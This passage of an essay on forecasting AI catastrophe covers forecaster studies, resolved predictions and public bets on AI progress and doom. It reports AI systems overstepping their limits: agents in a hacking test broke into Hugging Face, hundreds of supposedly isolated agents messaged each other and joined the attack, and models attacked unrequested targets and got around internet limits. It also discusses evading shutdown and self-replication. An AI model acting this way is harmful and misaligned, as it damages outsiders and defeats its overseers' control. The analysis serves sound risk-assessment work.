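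Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the "if no" forecasts from participants' other answers. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may come from different people and may not be exactly consistent with each other.

Participants also spent only about ten minutes on each question here except the first. Their answers to two policy questions suggest that such quick forecasts deserve little weight. When participants briefly considered whether the US would adopt at least four of twelve proposed AI policies, the median forecast was 65% in the concerned group and 15% in the skeptic group. After they spent about an hour on whether it would adopt at least five of the same twelve, the medians were 36% and 50%, respectively. The skeptics' median more than tripled even though the second target was harder to reach.

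### Copying itself, acquiring resources and evading shutdown

The first question in the table was the most likely of all those due by 2030 to bring members of the two groups closer together. The answer is yes if METR or a similar project concludes that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation "when operating 'in the wild'". METR, called ARC Evals in 2023, is an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities.

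The detailed rules are more lenient than that sounds. A model only has to produce workable plans for copying itself, not carry them out. The rules also accept "tests that closely simulate real-world conditions", so a model could qualify on laboratory tests alone. But they define evading shutdown as resisting it outside a controlled environment, which is hard to reconcile with accepting simulations.

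The rules also let the evaluators decide what counts as effective. A model that starts a backup on a rented server whenever someone stops one of its copies would meet a lenient standard. A strict evaluator might require the model to break into secured computing clusters and keep itself running across them.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In September, according to The Next Web, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some safeguards switched off. The model completed an attack nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared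 with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model.

Since the July attack reached a real company, the "in the wild" condition is no longer the main obstacle to answering yes. But both findings are about attacks on other people's computers, and an agent can be good at such attacks without being able to copy itself or survive a determined attempt to switch it off. When another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access in September, the company was able to stop the training run. The question is still open, but with four years left, the skeptics' 1% already looks too low.

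If the answer is yes, the median skeptic would put the probability of catastrophe at 1%, ten times the probability if the answer is no. One skeptic, with the alias James, objected that a model might have these abilities "only barely", and that people would respond by strengthening safeguards.

Members of the concerned group disagreed about what a yes answer would mean. Xander would raise a forecast from 35% to 45%, because powerful AI would be arriving sooner. Zoe would become slightly less worried, because evaluators would have caught the behaviour by 2030.

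### Disabling a system after it seeks power

The second question in the table is whether developers will try to "disable or destroy an AI system of their own creation" that cost at least $10 million, after it has shown power-seeking behaviour. Any one behaviour on a list given by Rosenberg and colleagues qualifies. The list includes taking control of a bank account, manipulating people into acting for the system, evading the developers' attempts to restrain it, and hacking on its own initiative.

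The attack on Hugging Face very probably counts as power-seeking by that list, which covers hacking for any reason, even though METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. The episode also resembles instrumental convergence, since the agents used harmful means to pursue an ordinary goal. But it is limited evidence for the general claim, because OpenAI had set these agents hacking tasks.

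Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during tests. The tests were misconfigured, so it is less clear that those models acted on their own initiative.

It is less clear whether any developer tried to disable a system. About a week after the July attack ended, OpenAI traced it to its own agents and moved to contain them. In August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. After the September incident, it said it would pause other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, which could also fit the list. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

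On a strict reading, none of this meets the condition, because the expensive system is the trained model, and a developer that pauses training or withholds a release still has the model and can use it again. On a looser reading, stopping a system from running, even temporarily, counts as disabling it. The September pause is the best case for a yes, because it covered much of what OpenAI's most capable models did and followed behaviour that appears on the list. The study didn't define "disable" or name a judge for this question, so people can reasonably disagree about whether the condition has been met.

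A yes answer would not bring the two groups' forecasts closer together. The concerned group's median forecast would be 30% and the skeptics' 0.2%, compared with 17.8% and 0.12% if the answer were no. The gap would be about 30 percentage points instead of 18, although the concerned group's forecast would be roughly 150 times the skeptics' either way.

The skeptics may have been imagining something much milder, though. Rosenberg and colleagues note that someone who doubts AI is dangerous will expect most yes answers to come from harmless cases that only technically qualify. Hundreds of agents attacking a real company may well worry such a person more than you would expect from the 0.2%. On the other hand, the developers' reaction fits several skeptics' prediction that people would restrain AI once it began to cause trouble.

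### Testing rules, code and mathematics

The testing question is whether the US government will have implemented "regulation requiring testing of AI systems before they are deployed". Events so far favor the skeptics, who thought this unlikely. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

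In June the government also ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute had asked its panel about restrictions on a model's first release, so this order did not count because both models were already out. The panel's median expert and median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would impose a first-release restriction on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction is different from a testing law, but these forecasts make the skeptics' 10% look somewhat low. The concerned group's 80% looks high, since the US has only four years left to pass and apply a testing law.

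Another of the study's policy questions requires enforced international agreements that stop AI research for at least six months, and the company pauses of 2026 also fall well short of that. The medians for this question were 5% and 3%.

The groups' forecasts on coding were close. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May. This doesn't show that AI can reliably write 10,000 lines without a bug, because engineers can accept code in small pieces and correct it later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* suggests that the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating AI progress, judging by recent test results. Even a yes on the coding question would not change the median skeptic's forecast of catastrophe.

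The mathematics question may produce the first clear surprise. It resolves yes if a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy agrees that prompts to an AI system identified the key pieces of a solution to the Collatz conjecture, an open Hilbert problem or an open Millennium Prize problem. The skeptics gave this a 20% chance, and the concerned group gave it 10%.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's regular survey, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of one of these problems. If mathematicians accept it as a full solution, the answer to the survey's question will very likely be yes.

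In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can check, and the company warned that the others might contain errors. One manuscript proves a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which is also a Millennium problem, but a special case would not satisfy the rule.

A yes would barely change either group's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. The skeptics' median would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the concerned group's would be slightly lower than if AI had failed. The achievement is therefore almost irrelevant to this dispute, although many people would once have taken it as a sign of superhuman ability.

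### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament allows a firmer test of the forecasters, because 38 of its 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on those questions. A second piece by the institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, summarises the results and gives the probability each group had assigned to four AI achievements.

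| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The olympiad result came five years before the experts' median date and ten years before the superforecasters'. Christiano and Yudkowsky had also made forecasts about that result.

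The table also shows how strongly these results favour the experts. They gave the MATH result 2.3 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the other three ratios are about 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

That would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A single result of this kind favours the experts by only about 3 to 1.

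Across questions in their own fields, the experts' accuracy was nearly identical to the superforecasters'. The experts were less accurate on some climate technologies, where they expected too much progress. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Climate and AI have different specialists, but the pattern suggests that experts expect fast progress in their own fields, which happened to be right for AI.

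The typical member of each group did no better than two simple methods, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue. These methods did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow trends.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants were more worried about the long run. The correlations were all close to zero. There could still be a link between accuracy on AI and views about AI risk, because the accuracy scores covered every subject in the tournament and only four of the results above are about AI. Even a clear link would be hard to interpret, since someone can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether people will keep it under control.

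These scores are also only indirect evidence about the 2023 study, because the institute recruited most of its concerned group from outside the tournament.

### Whether anyone has moved

If superforecasters underestimated AI progress, they might since have become more worried. The study's question on this can't be resolved yet because it depends on a new survey of the tournament's superforecasters in 2030. If their median risk estimate has reached 5% by then, the median skeptic would put the risk at 1%, compared with 0.02% if it has not. Few other events would change the skeptics' estimates as much.

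Later surveys suggest that superforecasters now expect powerful AI about as soon as experts do. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed, while experts gave 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median dates for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100. The two surveys used different tests for AGI and may not have involved the same people, so they don't show how far any individual's view moved.

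Superforecasters and experts also agree that smaller disasters are likely. In the panel's survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 62% among experts. Members of the public gave 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. A superforecaster can therefore think serious harm is likely and still give a very low chance of extinction.

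The same survey included a question about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance of happening by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The institute defines rapid progress as AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert had given a catastrophe caused by AI a 12% chance. The panels had different members, but the comparison gives no sign that experts as a whole have become more alarmed. The institute's written summary includes only the experts' medians for this question, so we can't tell from it whether superforecasters are approaching 5%.

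The last question in the table is whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Christiano, Soares, Ngo, Shah and Neel Nanda) will say by 2030 that their estimated probability of existential catastrophe has halved. The institute's panel reports don't help because they give results for groups. The question is also flawed because it doesn't record each person's 2023 estimate. If one of them gives 10% in 2030, someone will have to find an earlier figure for comparison or rely on that person's memory. There is no public sign so far that three of them have halved their estimates.

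There is also no published follow-up with the study's 22 participants, so nobody outside the group knows whether the events of 2026 changed their forecasts as they had predicted. One reason to doubt this is that concerned participants often expected new AI policies to barely change their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the study because of the new attention to AI risk. The institute could learn a good deal before 2030 by asking the same people for their forecasts again.

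## Public bets on AI progress and AI catastrophe

The 2023 study left some terms undefined, such as "disable". People who bet against each other have a strong reason to define such terms beforehand. The odds they accept also show roughly how confident they are, and once the terms of the bet are public, neither side can claim to have predicted something else.

In August 2026, two groups bet on whether AI will soon make the US economy grow explosively. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen think it may, and the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho doubt it. They negotiated the detailed terms on the social network X for about two days. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US output per person rises by at least 15% within a year at any point up to the end of 2033.

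The bettors measure the rise in output per person from its previous peak. If output per person fell by 10% in a recession and then grew by 16% in a year, it would be only about 4% above the old peak, so the rebound would not count. If official statistics ever include AI systems in the population, the bettors will still divide output by the number of humans. They also chose the data series, a rule for close calls and a way to appoint an arbiter.

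MacAskill's side risks $60,000 to win $240,000, so it gains on average if the chance of such growth is above 20%. But a winner might be much richer in a boom and have less use for the money. If each dollar were then worth half as much to them, the break-even chance would be 33%. Nobody has put money aside, so Ho could owe $200,000 and risk only his reputation by not paying.

This bet is a good test of the dispute between the "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" camps. It is a much weaker test of views about catastrophe, because Yudkowsky expects growth to stay fairly ordinary until everyone suddenly dies, and in that case Moll's side would be ahead until that happened.

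### Betting on the end of the world

If AI kills everyone, nobody can collect on a bet. The usual solution is for the optimist to pay the pessimist now, and for the pessimist to pay back a larger amount if humanity survives to an agreed year. This lets the pessimist spend the money before the catastrophe they expect.

Let p be the pessimist's estimate of the chance of doom by year T, and r the yearly interest rate after inflation. Having x now is worth as much as having x(1 + r)ᵀ in year T. On average, the pessimist expects to repay (1 − p)y, because nobody will have to repay anything if the world has ended. So the pessimist gains if

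x(1 + r)ᵀ > (1 − p)y

which is the same as

p > 1 − x(1 + r)ᵀ / y

The best-known bet of this kind is between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan gives the full terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He paid Yudkowsky $100 in early 2017, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. At zero interest, Yudkowsky has an expected gain only if the chance that AI ends the world in those 13 years is above 50%. At 2% interest, the $100 grows to about $129, so the break-even chance falls to about 35%.

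At 5.5% interest after inflation, $100 would double in 13 years, so Yudkowsky would gain even if the chance of doom were close to zero. Caplan therefore sees the deal mainly as a bet that interest rates will stay below that level. He thinks rates that high are very unlikely, but still far more likely than the catastrophe Yudkowsky predicts.

The terms define the end of the world narrowly. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, even if an AI has taken control of everything else. He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control.

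Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has taken the pessimist's side in two similar bets. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes the first. Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, and Colbourn must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) announced the second, in which Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to January 2030.

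The table shows how high the chance of doom must be for the pessimist to gain, at three interest rates.

| Bet | Length | No interest | 2% interest | 5% interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | 13 years | 50% | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | 3.7 years | 50% | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn | Just under 4 years | 50% | 46% | 40% |

Few worried people should accept the terms Colbourn did. The concerned group in the 2023 study ended with a median forecast of a 20% risk by 2100, so its typical member would lose money on average even if all of that risk fell before 2030. Caplan remarks that none of Yudkowsky's many followers had offered him the same bet before Colbourn. That shows few of them expected the world to end very soon, but they could still have thought the danger was large.

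All three bets are still open, and the optimists will learn little about this century's risk if they win. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, with three of those percentage points falling before 2030. If the world survives to 2030, the forecast should drop to 22/97, or about 23%. The record of such bets will also be one-sided, because nobody would be left to write down a pessimist's win. People in 2030 would see only wins for the optimists, even if the risk had been 40%.

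### Default, collateral and cheaper loans

The optimist also has to trust someone who doesn't expect to be alive when the repayment is due. Grilo allowed for the risk of not being paid in full. He assumed that his €10,000 would otherwise grow by 5% a year in global shares, to about €12,000, so the bet was worthwhile if he expected to receive at least 60% of the €20,000. From what he knew of Colbourn, he expected about 90% on average.

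The terms of a doom bet can't be read as a forecast of doom, because an optimist may demand a high return to cover the risk that the other person won't pay. Grilo asked for twice his money back even though he thought the yearly risk of human extinction was about one in ten million.

Collateral would protect the optimist, but it can remove the pessimist's reason to bet. If Colbourn had to lock away €20,000 to receive €10,000, he would have less to spend before any catastrophe than if he had not bet. A commenter under Grilo's post argued that Colbourn would do better to give €10,000 of his own money to PauseAI. Colbourn asked whether he could use a house as collateral, but he had heard from someone who had consulted a lawyer that such a contract would not be enforceable.

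Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, thought Colbourn had made a bad deal even given his own beliefs, because he could have borrowed €10,000 at a high interest rate, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 four years later. Stein-Perlman also argued that a pessimist can't gain from such a bet without spending the money before the catastrophe. If Colbourn saved the money, it would be useless if the world ended, and he would owe more than he had saved if the world survived.

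Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise and he might lose his collateral. Grilo added that access to a cheaper loan isn't a reason to refuse the bet. Someone who would gain from both should take the loan first and keep borrowing until further loans cost as much as the bet.

Caplan thinks pessimists in general would obviously borrow heavily to enjoy their last few years if they took their own view seriously, but he has never met one who claims to be doing so. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom by 2030. It has little force against someone who gives doom a 5% chance, since that person will almost certainly have to repay. Many worried people also want to prevent a catastrophe more than they want to enjoy the time before it, and bankruptcy would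 leave them less able to help if the world survives.

Colbourn mainly wanted to show that he meant what he said. He hoped the bet would persuade others to take the danger seriously, and thought €10,000 would do PauseAI far more good in 2024 than €20,000 would in 2028. One critic thought it slightly harmful to present a bet as a statement of belief when the bettor expects to lose money and expects the publicity to compensate. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money, but if people use bets as advertising, readers can't infer their beliefs from the odds.

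Yudkowsky's bet has the same problem. He asked Caplan to announce that he, Yudkowsky, strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed and was trying to exploit Caplan's unbroken record of winning bets to prevent that. He made the bet partly in that spirit, so it doesn't necessarily mean he put the chance of doom above 35%.

### The olympiad gold medal

Yudkowsky and Christiano avoided the problem of collecting by forecasting how AI would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad and staking credibility instead of money. The forecasts came out of their argument about whether takeoff would be gradual. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

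The result would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of two (16 to 8) if AI won gold, and Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1 (92 to 84) if it didn't. Christiano would have preferred more bets like it, because each one provides so little evidence.

He also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he warned that the result would mostly test his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so he could not draw a firm prediction about it from his belief that progress is smooth in crowded fields.

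In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced gold-level results. Willison (2025) reports in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that each company's system scored 35 of 42 points by solving the first five problems and failing the sixth. According to a comment on Christiano's post, he confirmed the outcome.

Yudkowsky had therefore given the better forecast on the medal, but the hardest problem remained unsolved, as Christiano had expected. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls the outcome less than clear-cut for this reason. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals provided little information about progress because, by bad luck, the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved.

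Christiano had foreseen that an AI might get lucky with an easy set of problems. But he had mainly worried about a specialised theorem prover doing so, whereas OpenAI described its system as a general-purpose language model that worked without special mathematical tools. The kind of system that won the medal is probably better evidence about the route to powerful AI than the medal itself, but the bet's terms did not cover it.

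Shortly before the result, the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, implied a 45% chance. In a comment there, Christiano listed his conditions for conceding. For example, a company could not report the best of a hundred attempts, and its system had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours.

He still found an ambiguity in the original terms, because Yudkowsky had once referred to the ability existing "by end of 2025", which would also allow attempts made after the contest. Christiano would have given that version about 10%. The July results made the difference irrelevant.

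Christiano also explained in that comment why his number had been low. He thought that people tend to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own area (he had competed in the olympiad himself), and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the forecast he most disagreed with. Christiano put more weight on the speed of progress, which had been near the top tenth of what he expected. He accepted that he had been surprised, but he doesn't say in his post or the comment whether he later raised his forecast for 2040.

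By then, other evidence had already shifted many people's views more than the bet would have. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* notes that many now gave a 40% chance of transformative AI by dates like 2029. It also reproduces public forecasts of when AI would win the medal, with a median date of 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later and 2026 in July 2024.

*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes someone else's bet on the same achievement, made with Michael Vassar. Vassar asked how winning such bets could lead people to change their views. Christiano addressed this problem by saying beforehand how he would change his own views, which few bettors do.

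### Seven milestones and two concessions

One bettor who did change his wider view was Matthew Barnett. In April 2022 a forum post claimed there was more than a 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this strongly overstated. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven milestones and bet that at most one of them would happen in time:

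- more than 80% on every subject in the exam-question test MMLU;
- more than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator;
- more than 80% on the hardest coding problems in a test called APPS;
- an olympiad gold medal;
- a training run that used a billion dollars' worth of computing, or an equivalent measure of computation;
- a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away at close to human speed;
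- a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even odds for January 2026 and 3 to 1 in their own favour for January 2030. Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the earlier date, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the later one.

Critics pointed out that these odds didn't contradict the claim that had provoked the bet. To gain from accepting, a person needed to think there was at least a 50% chance that two or more milestones would be met by 2026, or a 75% chance by 2030. Someone who thought dangerous AI was 30% likely could reasonably refuse both bets. Barnett answered that all seven milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one.

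Some readers didn't accept that the milestones had to come first. They argued that an AI might take over through software without being able to wash dishes, and one commenter imagined a system that wrote excellent code but understood the physical world little better than the AI of 2022. Barnett thought AI could do well on tests long before it changed the economy. He said he chose tests partly because people with either view of takeoff expected AI to pass them before AGI.

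So people could disagree sharply about AGI and still make similar forecasts about the bet. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 version, but he took it because, at 3 to 1 odds, he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even on average.

When an AI made a large advance on MATH a few months later, Barnett downloaded the problems and found that many were routine calculations. Until then, he had relied on other people who described them as difficult. At first he moved his AGI forecast by only a few years, because he thought he had learned more about the test than about AI.

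He later reviewed all seven milestones and decided nearly every prediction had been careless. For instance, if the existing trend in computing had continued, a training run would have passed his threshold within about three and a half years. He still thought he had been right about the dishwashing robot. Barnett conceded in March 2023, almost three years before the first deadline, and Besiroglu followed that December.

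By then Barnett had moved his median date for AI that would radically transform the human condition from about 2070 to 2047. In *Updating my AI timelines*, Barnett (2022) says that he had seen almost everyone else move to earlier dates, and that he now expected regulation to delay such AI by 3 to 10 years instead of 20. Losing the bet may have contributed to the change, because it made him examine the tests, but he also had reasons that the milestones couldn't have measured.

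One reader thought Barnett should now accept the original claim of dangerous AI within three to seven years. Barnett disagreed because he still saw a large gap between passing tests and changing the world. Missing all the milestones would have been good evidence against very short timelines, but passing them was weaker evidence in favour, because AI could pass them in many worlds where AGI was decades away.

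The offer had also affected the debate long before anyone lost the bet. The alarming post's author withdrew it, saying that it had not been constructive and that the bet was a better way to hold the discussion. Another commenter complained that the offer contained no argument but readers were treating it as one. Barnett replied that he had never meant it as an argument, and that fewer people would bet if they had to write an essay each time. Both were right, but the readers who treated the offer as evidence in 2022 were relying on the side that later conceded.

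### Offers and failed negotiations

Very few people accepted Barnett and Besiroglu's terms, although many forum members said they had short timelines. One reader wondered whether people's real beliefs differed from the ones they stated. People also had financial reasons to refuse. Helm-Burger, who accepted, could gain only a third of his stake over nearly eight years, and if his broader fears were right, money might matter less by the time he collected. He said he accepted to show that he took his beliefs seriously.

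Besiroglu had suggested repeated two-year contracts, so that people wouldn't have to wait until 2030 for any reward. A prospective taker also wanted to cancel the bet if the major AI companies deliberately slowed down. Another reader asked whether OpenAI's months of testing before releasing GPT-4 already counted as a deliberate slowdown. Such a clause would have caused a much bigger argument in 2026, when companies paused parts of their work.

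Christiano and Yudkowsky kept looking for better bets in the comments under Christiano's olympiad post. Yudkowsky named three things he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a $10 trillion training run, and a four-year doubling of the world economy before the end. Christiano didn't expect such pay ever to be common, or such a training run to come before people had faced the main danger from AI. That left only the doubling, which they had already discussed at length.

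Christiano then proposed that Yudkowsky could win the bet once four years of gradual growth were no longer possible. One sign would be a year of 50% growth right after a year of less than 10%. Christiano admitted that this was unsatisfying, because the bet might pay out only just before the world ended. He added that evidence usually weakens a worldview modestly and seldom proves it false.

Some people offer such generous odds that the bet doesn't show how likely they think the event is. *A bet for Samo Burja* offered $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years. The bettor would expect to profit only if the chance of that were above about 91%, but the post says the odds were meant to make a small bet interesting. The bettor had also left a well-paid job in machine learning to work on AI safety, and regarded the lost income as a much larger bet.

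Other bets are about AI's abilities or its place in the economy. Caplan has bet on whether AI can pass his exams, and the AI critic Gary Marcus has bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, on how many of ten tasks AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Such bets can show that a skeptic underestimated the technology, but they would not necessarily change the skeptic's view of catastrophe. The skeptics in the 2023 study expected very capable AI and still gave low forecasts of catastrophe.

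Caplan also has a $5,000 bet with Karnofsky on whether the world economy will change dramatically by the end of 2044. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky expects AI to make a dramatic difference but can't say whether it will be good or bad. Caplan expects AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. Unusually, Caplan is the judge, and Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it plausible that one of the bet's conditions came true.

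In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) disagree about a nearer-term question. Remmelt, who bet on a crash, gave himself about a 25% chance of winning by the end of 2026, and Marcus gave him about 4%. One of their conditions is that Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in a quarter. According to Fortune, it was $89 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, so Remmelt is very unlikely to win that way. Both expected AI to develop more gradually than forecasts of AGI by 2027 suggest, so the result can't settle the dispute about timelines.

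### What interest rates imply

Another argument is that investors in financial markets are already betting against AI transforming or ending the world soon. If they expected either outcome, they would change how much they save, and long-term interest rates would rise.

The argument works for both outcomes. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and more reason to borrow. So do people who expect to be dead. A standard formula in economics sums this up:

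r ≈ ρ + h + γg

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is people's ordinary impatience, h is the yearly chance that everyone dies, and g is how fast they expect their consumption to grow. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to them as they get richer.

If γ is 1 and we ignore impatience, interest rates would be 2% when everyone expects 2% growth and no risk of extinction. If everyone also expected a 3.3% yearly chance of extinction, rates would be about 5.3%. If they expected 15% growth a year and no risk of extinction, rates would be around 15%. On this argument, long-term rates of 2% would mean that investors expect neither explosive growth nor extinction during the life of the loans.

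Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky is a small version of the same trade. Yudkowsky is in effect borrowing from Caplan at about 5.5% a year. If he could otherwise borrow at 2%, he breaks even when the yearly chance of doom is about 3.3%, which compounds to the 35% over 13 years calculated earlier. Someone who thought the chance was higher should want to borrow on Caplan's terms, and if enough wealthy people agreed, their borrowing would push interest rates up.

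One reply is that investors may be wrong, even if rates show what they expect. The public forecasts for the olympiad medal moved by 14 years between July 2021 and July 2022, which is a reason not to treat a crowd's view of AI as settled. Another reply is that people who expect AI to be transformative may be too few, or have too little money, to affect the price of government debt.

Well-informed investors normally correct a mistaken price because they can profit by doing so. This works fairly well for explosive growth, since someone who bets on rising interest rates can collect when they rise. It works badly for extinction, because the investor profits only if other people become frightened some time before the disaster, which won't happen if it is sudden. Low interest rates are therefore better evidence about what investors think of a boom than about the risk of everyone dying.

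The formula also assumes that people share in the growth. Someone who expects AI to take their job might save more, to own stocks when wages fall, and if enough people did this, rates would fall. Governments, central banks and ageing populations also affect rates, so a rise wouldn't show that investors had begun to believe in transformative AI.

Share prices are no easier to interpret. An investor can buy Nvidia because they think AI is a useful product that will sell well for decades, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Extinction would make all shares worthless, so fear of it gives an investor no reason to prefer one company to another.

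## Whether the cruxes concerned scenarios of catastrophe

Most of the bets were about how fast AI will improve or whether the world will end, and hardly any were about how it would end. Someone who expects a superintelligence to seize control and someone who expects terrorists to use AI to build a virus could both have taken Colbourn's side against Grilo. But they would want very different things from governments and safety researchers, so it matters whether participants in the other formats found cruxes about scenarios.

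A crux is about scenarios if its answer changes which path to catastrophe someone expects. Maria and Tom's crux qualifies because, if dangerous behaviour becomes visible early, Maria has to give up the scenario in which it stays hidden until it is too late, though she may still fear a different one.

Other cruxes can change a forecast without changing the path to catastrophe that the forecaster has in mind. Some are about timing, such as whether advanced AI is five years away or fifty. Others are about which kinds of argument should change a forecast at all, or about how much to trust other forecasters. For example, if Maria heard that superforecasters had become much more worried, she might raise her own forecast without knowing what they were now afraid of.

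| Crux | Where it came up | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Does general intelligence take a few big insights or thousands of separate tools? | Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008 | Scenario |
| Does an AI that plans very well make dangerous plans by default? | Yudkowsky and Ngo, 2021 | Scenario |
| Will AI transform the economy before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful? | Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021 | Scenario and timing |
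| How far should anyone trust a very general idea? | Yudkowsky and Ngo, 2021 | Evidence |
| Can AI apply what it has learned to a very different setting? | Timelines dialogue, 2023 | Timing |
| Do models based on computing power capture most of what matters? | Timelines dialogue, 2023 | Evidence |
| Will AI be able to copy itself and evade shutdown? | 2023 study | Scenario |
| Will a technology exist that could kill everyone? | 2023 study | Scenario |
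| Will careful people accept a theoretical solution to alignment? | 2023 study | Scenario and evidence |
| Will superforecasters or alignment researchers change their estimates? | 2023 study | Trust |
| Will progress accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research? | "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology", 2025 | Scenario and timing |
| When will AI win an olympiad gold medal? | Yudkowsky and Christiano's forecasts | Timing |
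| Will US output per person grow by 15% in a year? | MacAskill and Moll's bet, 2026 | Timing |

Seven of these 13 cruxes are at least partly about scenarios of catastrophe, though someone else might sort a few differently. All seven come from conversations, published statements or the 2023 study. The two from bets and staked forecasts are about timing, probably because people can settle a bet on growth or a medal, but would see how a catastrophe comes about only if it happened.

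### Which catastrophe each group expected

The best evidence on scenarios comes from a survey suggested by a participant in the 2023 study. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups to estimate the likelihood of each of eleven non-overlapping outcomes by 2100. "Powerful AI" means AI that outdoes human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Well-being is the median person's score out of ten.

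| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| People use powerful AI to cause extinction on purpose | 0.5% | 0.03% |
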